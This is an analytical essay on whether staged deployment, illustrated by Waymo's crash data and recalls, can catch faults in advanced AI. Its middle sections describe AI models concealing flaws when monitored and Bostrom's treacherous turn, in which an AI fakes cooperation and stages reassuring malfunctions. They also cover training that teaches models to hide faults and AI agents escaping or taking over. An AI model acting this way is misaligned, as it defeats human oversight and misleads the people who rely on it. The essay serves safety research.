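Waiting longer between releases helps only if developers can find a system's faults in time to repair them. Several AI safety researchers doubt that this will always be possible with advanced AI. People can correct a system after release only if they survive its failures and notice them, and if the system is not deliberately hiding them. The failures Waymo has corrected met all three conditions, but a technology can meet one and not another. An explosion, for example, is easy to notice but impossible to undo. People can withdraw a slow poison from sale, but only after someone detects it.

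### Failures that rule out another attempt

NASA's Viking 1 lander had been working on Mars for six years when engineers sent it a software update on 11 November 1982. The lander's battery was wearing out, and the update was meant to stop it from discharging below a minimum voltage. The update also accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive anything from Earth, so engineers could not send a repair. They tried to work out where the antenna might be pointing but never regained contact.

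Eliezer Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, treats the lander as a warning to anyone who plans to correct mistakes later. (ASI, or artificial superintelligence, is AI far more intelligent than people.) NASA had foreseen the need to repair faults remotely and had built a channel for doing so. But the lander was on Mars, out of physical reach, so an error that broke the channel left the engineers with nothing else to try. Yudkowsky compares the channel to an aeroplane's wings, which hold the plane up but do not make it weightless.

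A bad software update could conceivably cut Waymo's cars off from the company too, but employees could then drive out and tow them back. Yudkowsky fears that nobody could recover a superintelligent system that had turned against people, because it could kill the people who would have repaired it.

Yudkowsky calls the first release of an AI system powerful enough to make a catastrophic error the "first critical try." In a 2022 statement that Carlsmith (2024) quotes in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, he accepts that developers can gather many kinds of information from weaker systems beforehand, but says they can't learn from a sufficiently catastrophic error once they are running a powerful one.

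A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay illustrates the difference between a critical try and a deadline with an asteroid heading for Earth. If there is time to send several missions to deflect it, engineers lose time when a mission fails, but they learn something from the failure. A shield close to Earth is a critical try, because nobody can see how well it works until the asteroid arrives.

Yudkowsky argues against plans like OpenAI's, which rely on releasing weaker versions first, because a project can include many small attempts and still allow only one attempt overall. For example, a company can redesign its shoe repeatedly, but most founders can't start again if they run out of money.

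He also denies that steady progress is enough, because people must be able to make repairs before the next change arrives. His example is the Maginot Line, the fortifications France began building along its borders in 1929. France left a gap at the Ardennes forest because its commanders thought a German army would need at least three days, and probably a week, to get through, which would give them time to bring up troops. In 1940 the Germans got through faster than the French could respond, and France fell. The German battalions crossed the border one after another, but France could not rebuild its defences between one battalion and the next. Some readers dispute his military history, saying that the line was meant to push any attack north into Belgium, but his point about speed doesn't depend on that.

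Joe Carlsmith, who worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy when he wrote his essay, thinks the idea of a critical try is easy to misuse. Someone who sips from a new bottle of water is making a critical try, because they couldn't learn from the mistake if the water contained a deadly poison. But the water is very unlikely to be poisoned, so a failure isn't probable just because it would be final. Carlsmith adds that people sometimes get complicated things right the first time, as with the Moon landing. They practise where less is at stake, in settings similar enough to the real one that success there justifies confidence. He thinks the worry about AI is largely that developers won't be able to practise this way.

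### Learning something and learning enough

Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, made a similar distinction in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022). He agreed with Eliezer Yudkowsky that developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but disagreed that they can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before then. He complained that Yudkowsky often slid from one claim to the other. He wrote that researchers already had small models of alignment failures to study, and standards for understanding a model's internals that they could not yet meet. Sam Marks, another alignment researcher, objected at the time that talk of a first critical try played down the value of trial and error on all the other tries.

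Yudkowsky now says that he never proposed learning nothing from earlier systems or solving the problem by theory alone. A commenter on the 2026 essay defends him with an analogy. Alice asks Bob whether they will sell enough paintings to cover this month's rent, and Bob replies that she is forgetting how selling paintings brings in money. This doesn't answer her question, because she already knows that and is asking whether they will sell enough.

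Marks replied in the same discussion, and the two sides are closer than their tone suggests. He also expects critical tries. He thinks each level of AI capability carries some probability of a catastrophe from which humanity can't recover, and that work with weaker AI can lower that probability substantially. The size of the reduction depends on how long people have with the weaker systems, how well they use the time, and how closely those systems resemble the stronger ones. He describes the remaining disagreement as quantitative and says Yudkowsky's essay does nothing to settle it.

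Yudkowsky's historical cases show that careful people with relevant experience can still fail. NASA, for instance, lost its Mars Observer probe three days before it was due to enter orbit, on a mission that cost $813 million. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve, built up during eleven months of weightlessness, and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA could put a probe in a vacuum chamber on Earth, but couldn't keep one weightless there for eleven months. Yudkowsky thinks the step from AI that can't kill everyone to AI that can is far bigger than the step from a vacuum chamber to space. He may be right, but he chose failed missions as his examples, so they don't show how often such missions fail.

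A former aerospace engineer in the comments gives rough failure rates for cubesats, very small satellites that universities often build. Until about 2009, roughly half never made contact after launch or went silent within days. The failure rate later fell to around 20%. The engineer credits much of the improvement to serious companies launching many identical satellites and to beginners buying parts that had already flown. On this account, experience helped most when the next satellite was nearly a copy of the last one.

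Yudkowsky accepts that a company can learn from failures in use, and Waymo's record is good evidence of this. But he doubts that lessons from survivable failures are enough to get through one that isn't survivable, which Waymo has never had to do. Its worst possible crash would kill people and might put the company out of business, but other companies could still build driverless cars.

In 2022, Christiano conceded that although people usually solve technical problems by fixing failures as they appear, companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment. If so, nothing will force them to solve it until it is too late. He concluded that this made the institutional problem much harder but had less effect on the scientific one. Waymo was in a different position, because a taxi service with frequent crashes would not be a valuable product.

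Although he believes in learning from experiments, he said in a lecture in Toronto in November 2026 that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years (Wells 2026, *Driverless*). By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge and people would be unable to stop them. He had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. A few days later, speaking as a private citizen, he said that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

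Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project adds that there may be more than one critical try. In his comment on Yudkowsky's essay, he expects each generation of AI to help build the next, so people would have to get several generations right in a row. If two of these tries each had an independent one-in-three chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure would be 1 − (2/3)², or about 56%. Kokotajlo puts the overall chance of failure at 80% or 90% if companies keep racing as they now plan to.

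Kokotajlo also describes two ways to reduce the danger. Developers can test the AI in conditions very close to those of its real use, so that less about the critical try is new. They can also add monitoring and backup so that a failure is not a catastrophe. Staged release can help with both.

### Faults that nobody sees

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, worries about failures that people could survive and repair if they knew about them. Engineers in most fields try a design, see what goes wrong and then change it. Wentworth points out that this method stops working if they can't see what goes wrong.

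He imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers could fix the bugs, but it is easier to stop the program from reporting them. The dashboard improves, but customers are no better off. Their experience probably gets worse over time, because nobody is finding the new bugs either.

Wentworth thinks AI companies do much the same when they train models on human approval. The standard technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge a model's outputs and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. Training reduces the faults that judges can recognise, but not the kinds they consistently overlook. It may increase those if the faulty answers look better than the honest ones. This can happen even if the model isn't clever and doesn't want to deceive anyone. Wentworth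 calls RLHF "uniquely terrible" among alignment methods because it makes the remaining problems harder to see.

One critic answered that this treats iteration as something that either works or fails, when RLHF actually fixes some problems and hides others, and could be enough if alignment turns out to be moderately difficult. Wentworth replied that companies will train away the obvious faults anyway because customers complain about them. He thinks extra research on RLHF would rarely make the difference. This is an argument about how alignment researchers should spend their time, and one can accept it without thinking that RLHF does more harm than good. Christiano, who invented RLHF, takes a middle position. Patel reports that Christiano expects better grading of models to help for the next few generations.

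If Waymo trained its software only to avoid errors flagged by the Critic, its automated reviewer, the cars might learn to make the mistakes the Critic misses. But a collision would still show up in a police report and in the other driver's insurance claim. A chatbot's wrong advice may produce no such record, and training on the user's approval would reward the mistake.

Some faults stay hidden even though no one has trained a system to hide them. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and laboratory tests of the fuel did not reveal its harm to people's health. Researchers would have needed a test lasting decades with a very large number of people to see the harm, and selling the fuel was, in effect, that test. Iterative deployment eventually produced this information, but only after the public had been breathing lead for years.

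In other cases, people don't know what to ask. Wentworth imagines someone asking a future AI model to design a cheap fusion generator that anyone could build in a garage. The generator works, and its owner shares the plans online, but nobody has thought to ask whether someone could easily turn it into a bomb. More testing of how well it generates power would not have helped, because it already does that well.

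People could have an AI suggest the questions, but they would then have to judge its answers. Wentworth describes a medieval lord watching an enemy prepare gunpowder, which looks to him like a strange ritual with dung and coal. One adviser warns that the powder will explode, and another says that the ritual lets the enemy see from afar. The lord knows too little chemistry to tell which of them is right. He could try the recipe himself, but he would be following instructions he doesn't understand from someone he may not be able to trust. The lord's position is extreme, though. People can often check an answer they could not have produced, and Christiano thinks that in research, checking an answer is almost always much easier than producing one.

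### Systems that wait

In 2014, Nick Bostrom used driverless vehicles to argue against trusting a good safety record. In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his book *Superintelligence*, he imagines a future in which automated cars sometimes crash and engineers respond by making them smarter. The accident rate falls, and people conclude from real data that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then apply this lesson to a much more general AI. It behaves well in every test, so they release it, with disastrous results.

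Bostrom argues that an AI with harmful goals has a reason to cooperate while people can still switch it off, and loses that reason once they can't. He calls the moment when its behaviour changes a treacherous turn. He writes that "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous." Before the turn, extra intelligence makes the AI behave better because it understands more clearly what people want to see.

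He also describes how an AI might corrupt the repair process by malfunctioning on purpose in some interesting and reassuring way. The engineers would shut it down, study the failure, believe they had learned something, and then trust their next system more than they should. A company that relied on learning from incidents would be especially easy to mislead in this way.

Repeated releases are much less likely to expose a flaw if the model conceals it. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a serious flaw and each release has a probability of 0.3 of exposing it, independently of the others. The chance that the flaw goes unnoticed through ten releases is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. If the model hides the flaw whenever it detects monitoring, and the probability of exposure falls to 0.001 per release, that chance rises to 0.999¹⁰, or about 99%.

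A clean record should also change developers' beliefs by different amounts in the two cases. Suppose they start out thinking the model is as likely to have the flaw as not. In the first case, ten releases without trouble should lower their estimate from 50% to just under 3%. In the second, the same record should lower it only to 49.7%, and they would need about 3,600 such releases to learn as much as from ten in the first. Unless they know whether the model is hiding anything, they can't tell which calculation applies, because both records look the same.

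AI models sometimes try to work out whether they are in a test, which cars don't do. Kokotajlo notes that NASA can send up a dummy that weighs as much as an astronaut because a rocket doesn't try to tell a test from a real flight. Christiano said in November 2026 that AI models already adjust their behaviour to what they think an evaluator wants (as reported in Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

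But the calculation assumes that the model is good at hiding its flaw from the start. Marks suggested in 2022 that AI systems may begin to deceive people before they can do it competently, which would give developers some chances to catch them. If the model in the example hid its flaw badly for its first three releases and perfectly after that, the developers would have a 66% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.7³). Carlsmith likewise expects that people might catch AI systems attempting to take over, and that people might learn from it. Early release looks much better on this view, because many people would use the models while the models are still bad at deception.

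Christiano gave two further reasons for hope. Training rewards impressive performance, so it should weed out any system that pretends to be less capable than it is. He also thought that researchers could study deception before it became dangerous. The first reason applies more to hidden abilities than to hidden aims. An AI that wanted power could do excellent work in the meantime, and its developers would reward it.

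Catching a model pursuing an unwanted aim is useful only if the developer responds well. Training might remove the aim, or it might only teach the model to hide it better, which is the problem Wentworth describes. The developer might also carry on despite the discovery. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, one participant hoped that tools for examining a model's internals would catch such failures in time. Another replied that the company would keep going anyway, because otherwise OpenAI would catch up.

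A philosophical objection to the whole argument is that if good behaviour is exactly what a treacherous AI would show, no amount of it can count in an AI's favour. In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, Danaher, a legal academic sympathetic to Bostrom's concerns, compares Bostrom's reasoning to a defence of belief in God. Sceptical theists say that suffering which appears pointless may serve some purpose beyond human understanding, so nobody can infer that it is pointless. Bostrom similarly argues that nobody can infer that an AI is benevolent because it appears to be. Danaher thinks this reasoning has serious drawbacks and could even count against the position it is meant to defend.

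Danaher's comparison is a fair warning against treating a clean record as sinister, but researchers can still look for evidence that a model will make a treacherous turn. They can examine its internal activity, or test it in conditions that it can't distinguish from ordinary use. If those methods work, they can separate an honest model from one that is waiting for a chance to misbehave. A long run of good behaviour in public, which is the kind of evidence Waymo has supplied for its cars, can't separate the two by itself.

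How much warning people would get also depends on how AI systems might take over. Carlsmith ties the first critical try to the moment when AI gains a "decisive strategic advantage", roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans. From then on, people are safe only if AI chooses not to use that ability, and they may not know that the moment has passed. He distinguishes four types of this advantage.

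| Type of advantage | What would bring humans down | Prospects for avoiding it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI agent acts without help from any other | People can avoid it by keeping the rest of the world strong relative to each AI system |
| Coordination | Several agents work together | Harder, because people may need some AI agents to restrain others |
| Short-term correlation | Many agents seek power at around the same time without working together | Harder still, because stopping agents from coordinating does not prevent it |
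| Long-term correlation | Many agents seek power over a long period without working together | Easier than the short-term type, because people have time to correct each case |

Gradual deployment would help most against scattered attempts by AI agents to take power over a long period, and least against a single agent that could succeed on its first attempt. If one agent escaped from a laboratory and another escaped six months later, people might have the first under control before the second became a problem, much as Waymo can restrict freeway driving after an incident while it works on a repair. If the two escaped within days of each other, people would have far less time. Carlsmith points out that this could happen without the agents planning it together. A war or natural disaster might give many agents the same opportunity at once, and one agent's visible bid for power might prompt others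 to join in.

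## How strong the crash evidence is

Waymo can serve as an example for AI developers only if its cars are safer than human drivers. Most of the evidence comes from the company's safety hub, a web page where Waymo compares its crashes with the human benchmark. Besides the 82% reduction in injury crashes, Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death and 82% fewer that set off an airbag in any vehicle, based on data through June 2026.

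Those percentages imply that Waymo had about 183 injury crashes, including three serious ones, where human drivers would have had about 1,024, including 58 serious ones.

| City | Rider-only miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
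| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Waymo's crash rate doesn't vary much between cities, but the human benchmark is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. San Francisco accounts for 30% of Waymo's miles and more than half of the crashes in the benchmark. The overall reduction would still be large without San Francisco, at about 73%. But the headline figure depends heavily on how accurately Waymo has estimated the human crash rate there.

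The reduction also varies widely by crash type. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, against 404 in the benchmark. It had 7 with pedestrians, against 93, and 9 with cyclists, against 65. The gap is much smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 against 169, and these make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

The hub's data can also show whether failures have grown faster than miles as Waymo expanded. Waymo's published figures through December 2025 covered 170.7 million miles, and the fleet drove about 100 million more in the next six months. In the four cities that both sets of figures cover, Waymo had 0.71 injury crashes per million miles through the end of 2025 and roughly 0.6 in the first half of 2026. The rate of airbag crashes rose slightly, from 0.28 to about 0.32. Neither change is large enough to suggest that rapid growth has made the cars much safer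 or more dangerous on ordinary streets.

### How the human benchmark is built

Waymo's researchers build the benchmark from police reports and state mileage figures for the counties where the cars operate. They include only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road that Waymo uses, and leave out freeways. Since some parts of a city are more dangerous than others, they also weight each area by how much Waymo drives there. If Waymo does most of its driving downtown, the benchmark reflects mostly downtown crashes.

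The researchers also correct for crashes that are never reported to the police. Waymo has to tell NHTSA about any crash in which someone alleges an injury, but NHTSA estimates that the police never hear about 32% of injury crashes between human drivers. The researchers therefore divide the police figure by 0.68, which raises it by about 47%. This correction is based on a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that reporting may differ from place to place. Without it, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower. The researchers make no such correction for airbag crashes or serious injuries.

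The right benchmark for Waymo's crash rate is the number of crashed vehicles per mile on all roads, because Waymo counts each of its own vehicles that crashes. In 2022 Americans had 5.9 million police-reported crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A common mistake is to compare Waymo's rate with the number of crashes per mile, which makes human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

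Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault for both its own cars and human drivers, which avoids arguments about blame. If a driver runs into a Waymo waiting at a red light, the crash counts against Waymo. A crash doesn't count if nothing touched the Waymo, even if the car's behaviour contributed to it. Police data also leave out vehicles that weren't hit, so the comparison is consistent, but it misses one kind of harm a driverless car could do.

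The benchmark doesn't adjust for the time of day, because the available mileage data are annual averages. It also includes drunk drivers, distracted drivers and people in cars without modern safety features. That makes it a good estimate of what would happen if Waymo replaced typical driving in these cities. It is less useful for judging whether Waymo's cars drive as well as a sober, attentive person in a new car.

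### What other studies found

Kusano and colleagues developed the hub's methods in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, Waymo's own peer-reviewed study of its first 56.7 million rider-only miles. They sorted crashes into eleven types and compared each with police data. According to the website Human Progress, they found 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections, 92% fewer with pedestrians and 82% fewer with cyclists. The hub's latest figures for those types are 96%, 93% and 86%, so the pattern has held as mileage has grown almost fivefold.

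The most useful outside check is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. Waymo adjusts for unreported crashes by scaling up the human figures. The IIHS researchers instead read companies' descriptions of 736 crashes and kept only the 22% for which they judged that a reasonable person would or might have called the police. For Waymo's driverless cars, that left 64 crashes in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same areas. For injury crashes, the rate was 81% lower.

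Teoh and colleagues' results for San Francisco were less favourable to Waymo. Its overall crash rate there was only 35% lower than that of human drivers, and its injury crash rate was about 76% lower, compared with the hub's 90%. One reason is that they compared Waymo with drivers across a much wider area, including Oakland, and did not weight the comparison towards the streets where Waymo drives. Their human benchmark was 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, less than a fifth of the hub's. Waymo's weighting is reasonable, because its cars spent those years mostly in the dense city, but the 90% figure depends on it. In Austin, the IIHS researchers found a slightly higher crash rate for Waymo than for humans, but this was based on two crashes.

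IIHS chose its own method, but its study isn't completely independent of Waymo. It used mileage that Waymo published voluntarily, and two IIHS researchers had worked with Waymo researchers on a checklist for such studies. No other company publishes enough mileage to calculate its crash rate the same way. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), institute president David Harkey says the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but that the federal data are not good enough for monitoring a large expansion.

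Insurance claims add evidence about fault, because people usually claim against a driver they hold responsible. A study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re covered 25.3 million driverless miles and shares several authors with Waymo's crash studies. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, reports that the study found nine property damage claims and two injury claims, 88% and 92% fewer than human drivers would have had. Compared with drivers of recent models, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so newer cars explain little of Waymo's advantage.

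Two injury claims is a small number, though. Based on the percentages, human drivers would have had about 25. The true reduction could be as low as about 70%, allowing only for chance in Waymo's count.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) covers all the companies that report driverless crashes to NHTSA. Jang is the sole author and names no funder. Jang had no mileage data to calculate crash rates, so the paper compares the mix of crash types with that in a national sample of human drivers' crashes. An AI model sorted the written reports into types. Two differences appeared under every definition Jang tried. The share of driverless crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half the share for human drivers, and the share involving only one vehicle was at most 56% of the human share.

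In serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle from behind about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them from behind. For human drivers the two numbers are equal by definition. Teoh and colleagues estimated that Waymo's cars were struck from behind 40% less often than human drivers, which suggests that the cars aren't causing these crashes by braking too sharply, although the difference could be due to chance.

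Jang's study also shows the limits of crash reports that companies write themselves. In 26 crashes, the recorded damage showed that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle. The AI model, which had only the company's description, identified this in seven of them.

Another problem, raised in both outside studies, is that driverless cars often have nobody in them, so there are fewer people to hurt. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS sample were empty. Jang found that someone was injured in 28% of the more serious driverless crashes and 66% of comparable human ones. Among driverless cars with passengers, the figure was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Empty cars affect how severe the crashes are, not how often they happen. Airbags also go off in an empty Waymo, and airbag crashes are down by as much as injury crashes, so empty seats can't explain most of the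 reduction.

Together, the studies leave little doubt that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes per mile than typical human drivers on city streets. Their results differ mainly in the size of the reduction, and the lowest overall estimates are still around 70%.

### Whether the cars prevent deaths

Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so it takes far more driving to estimate how often they happen. Suppose fatal crashes happen independently at a constant rate of r per mile. The chance of none in n miles is then e^(−rn). This falls to 5% when rn is about 3, so a company with no fatal crashes in n miles can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 3/n.

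Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, applied this to driverless cars in 2016. The United States then had about 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance a fleet would have to drive without a death to show it was at least as safe as human drivers. Waymo's 271.3 million miles fall short of that by about a week's driving.

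Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies the safety of driverless cars, made a similar calculation in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, when Waymo was giving 50,000 rides a week. He rounded the requirement up to 300 million miles and estimated that Waymo would take about 20 years to drive that far. He called Waymo's statements that it was already saving lives "hype".

The 20-year estimate was far too long because Waymo grew so quickly. At its recent pace, it will pass 300 million miles by about September 2026. But Koopman's calculation also required that nobody die, and at least two fatal crashes had involved driverless Waymos by the end of 2025. In San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding driver hit a line of vehicles stopped in traffic, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. In Tempe, Arizona, that September, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo that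 was yielding to a pedestrian, and another driver then hit the motorcyclist and fled. According to published accounts, neither Waymo was to blame.

The hub's figures imply three crashes with a serious injury or death by June 2026, so at most three can have been fatal. That count excludes freeway crashes and any cases in which Waymo was still waiting for a police report.

With two fatal crashes, the 95% upper limit on the fatal crash rate is about 6.3/n, where n is the number of miles driven, instead of the 3/n that applies when there are none. Over 271.3 million miles, this comes to 2.3 per 100 million, about twice the national rate of 1.09 that RAND used. To get the limit below that rate, Waymo would have to reach a total of about 578 million miles without another fatal crash.

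But that national rate is not a fair comparison, because it includes freeways and rural roads and counts deaths, whereas the Waymo figure counts vehicles in fatal crashes. Teoh and colleagues give data for a better one. In the cities they studied, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles on ordinary streets, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's distance. If Waymo were no safer than human drivers, it would still have had a 6% chance of being in two or fewer and a 15% chance of being in three or fewer. This suggests that Waymo is safer, but it falls short of the usual standard of proof.

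If we exclude the two crashes because Waymo didn't cause them, we must also exclude from the benchmark the fatal crashes that human drivers didn't cause. If that were half of them, the benchmark would fall to about 1.1 per 100 million miles. Waymo would then need to drive roughly 270 million miles without causing a death to show a lower rate, and it has driven almost exactly that far.

So Koopman's conclusion that the question is open was still correct in mid-2026, although the evidence was much closer to settling it than he had expected. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to test for a difference in deaths, and it doesn't report deaths separately.

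"Hype" now seems too strong a word, however. Waymo's cars have had three serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58, so they probably prevent some deaths too, unless their few crashes are unusually deadly. Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own car in place of each driver. The simulated car avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but Waymo designed both the car and the simulation.

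More miles also won't solve the problem Reimer pointed out, which is that Waymo's software keeps changing. Koopman's calculation assumes that no update ever introduces a new defect. In the paper on insurance pricing, Jang estimated that even with 116 million miles of data, an insurer should give Waymo's record in a particular city a weight of between 0.12 and 0.46, and give the rest to its average across cities.

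### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation helped cause a power cut in San Francisco that affected about 130,000 customers at its peak. Traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Many of Waymo's cars stopped at junctions or in the street and held up traffic, and the company suspended its service until the next day.

The cars had a rule to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops. According to Waymo's account a few days later, they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes sent a request for a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go. This worked well when one light failed. When hundreds failed at once, the requests arrived faster than the staff could answer them, and the cars waited.

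The stalled cars had almost no effect on Waymo's safety figures because a car that stops in the road without touching anything doesn't count as a crash, even if it holds up traffic and endangers a patient in an ambulance. A fleet could therefore lower its crash rate by stopping whenever it was unsure, while causing more harm through delays.

The power cut also matters because so many cars failed for the same reason at the same time. The margins of error on Waymo's crash rates are calculated as if crashes were independent, as they mostly are for human drivers. One person misjudging a turn in Phoenix doesn't make a stranger in Los Angeles more likely to misjudge one. But Waymo's cars share software and remote staff, so one fault can affect them all.

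An average crash rate can hide this kind of risk. At its current rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, Waymo would have about 134 in the roughly 200 million miles it now drives each year. Suppose it also had a hidden fault that would cause 500 injury crashes in one day, but only once every 20 years on average. Its long-run rate would rise to about 0.8 per million miles, still far below the human benchmark of 3.77, and a given year's data would have about a 95% chance of containing no sign of the fault. The average would still be a good guide to a passenger's risk on a typical trip, but a city's emergency services could learn very little from it about how bad a single day could be.

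Experience with failures that hit the whole fleet at once should be measured in years, not miles. A thousand cars driving on the same day all meet the same power cut, so together they provide one observation of how the fleet copes. Waymo has offered driverless rides to the public for about six years without a fleet-wide accident that injured many people. The formula used for deaths gives 3/6 a year, so this record can rule out only a rate above one such accident every two years. Even that overstates the evidence, because for most of those years the fleet was much smaller and ran older software.

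AI models raise the same problem on a larger scale, because a developer may serve one model to hundreds of millions of people.

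## Whether incidents led to fixes that worked

Waymo's record supports iterative deployment of AI only if it includes cases in which the company found a fault, changed something, and the fault went away. A low crash rate alone doesn't show this, because the cars may have driven well from the start or improved for other reasons.

Recalls are the best public record of such cases, because Waymo has to tell NHTSA what went wrong, when it happened and what it did in response. The table lists eight recalls in the order Waymo filed them. The last column gives the time from the first known incident until every affected car had the fix.

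| Filed | Incident | Cause | Vehicles | Remedy | Time to remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2024 | Two cars hit the same towed pickup | Wrong prediction of the pickup's path | 444 | Software | 32 days |
| Jun 2024 | A car hit a utility pole in an alley | Software underrated the pole, and the map lacked a road edge | 672 | Software and map | 16 days |
| May 2025 | 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers | Faults in detecting barriers or reacting to them | 1,212 | Software | About 2 years |
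| Dec 2025 | Cars drove past stopped school buses | Cars judged that they were in the bus's way | 3,067 | Software | 56 days, but incidents continued |
| May 2026 | A car slowed for a flooded road but did not stop | Software allowed driving on at reduced speed | 3,791 | Limits on where and when cars drive | Same day, as a stopgap |
| Jun 2026 | Cars drove into freeway construction zones | Cars missed the zone or gave other hazards priority | 3,871 | Software and operating changes | 79 days, but incidents continued |
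| Nov 2026 | Cars drove in closed freeway lanes | "Unusual circumstances", according to Waymo | 4,488 | No freeway driving | No permanent fix yet |
| Nov 2026 | A collision where an officer was directing traffic | Something briefly hid the officer from the car | 4,488 | Software | Completed 6 November |

### Towed trucks, poles and gates

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards along a middle turn lane, at an angle that left it sticking out into the next lane. A Waymo coming up behind mispredicted the pickup's path and hit it. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup. Neither collision injured anyone. Waymo discussed them with the regulator within four days and finished updating its cars on 12 January, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024).

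The next recall came after a Waymo pulling over in a Phoenix alley hit a wooden utility pole at low speed. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), Waymo listed four conditions that were all necessary for such a collision. Two were that the map lacked a hard edge between the pole and the road, and that nothing else near the pole was something the car would avoid. Waymo corrected the software and the map.

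None of the later recalls involves a towed vehicle or a pole, which is mild evidence that the fixes worked. Waymo called the towing arrangement exceptionally rare, so its cars may not have encountered another one since the update. But the fleet is now about ten times as large, so it has had far more chances to repeat the mistake.

Waymo took much longer to fix collisions with chains and gates. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024 and soon cited seven collisions with such barriers, the earliest from December 2022. Waymo says it had already noticed the problem and was working on it. It later told the agency about nine more collisions, the last on 11 December 2024, when Waymo was still rolling out the final update. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo said the update had "significantly reduced the likelihood" of these collisions, a weaker claim than saying it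 had ended them. The company decided on a recall in May 2025, more than four months after the last car got the update.

In five of the eight cases, Waymo had updated every affected car before it filed the recall. The company argues that the recall process doesn't suit software that is improved continuously (Wilson, 2026, *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*). That complaint is reasonable, but it matters more that outsiders can't tell from the filings whether the repairs worked. Waymo did not give the rate of a fault before and after the update in any filing through June 2026.

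### School buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing the road. Starting in September 2025, some of Waymo's cars stopped for these buses but drove on too soon.

One of Waymo's own updates had caused the problem, as the company explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo had programmed its cars not to block priority vehicles, including school buses. On 20 August it released software with a new method of predicting what other road users would do, and by mid-September it had deployed this widely. The updated software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to clear the way. The rule about priority vehicles had not caused this behaviour before, but it became dangerous when Waymo changed another part of the software,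 and any developer that releases frequent updates runs the same risk.

Waymo's own monitoring detected the first known case of one of its cars passing a stopped school bus, on 22 September. The car slowed to 5 mph and then drove past the bus. But media reports prompted the regulator, NHTSA, to open an investigation on 17 October, according to its notice, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Those reports concerned a Waymo in Georgia, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

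Waymo's engineers identified in October why its vehicles were driving past stopped school buses, and the company finished sending out a correction on 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations for the behaviour, the last on 14 November. When it announced a recall on 5 December, it said it believed the updates had "meaningfully improved performance" (Shepardson, 2025, *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*). Authorities in Texas had asked Waymo to suspend service in school districts, but it refused, saying its fixes were sufficient.

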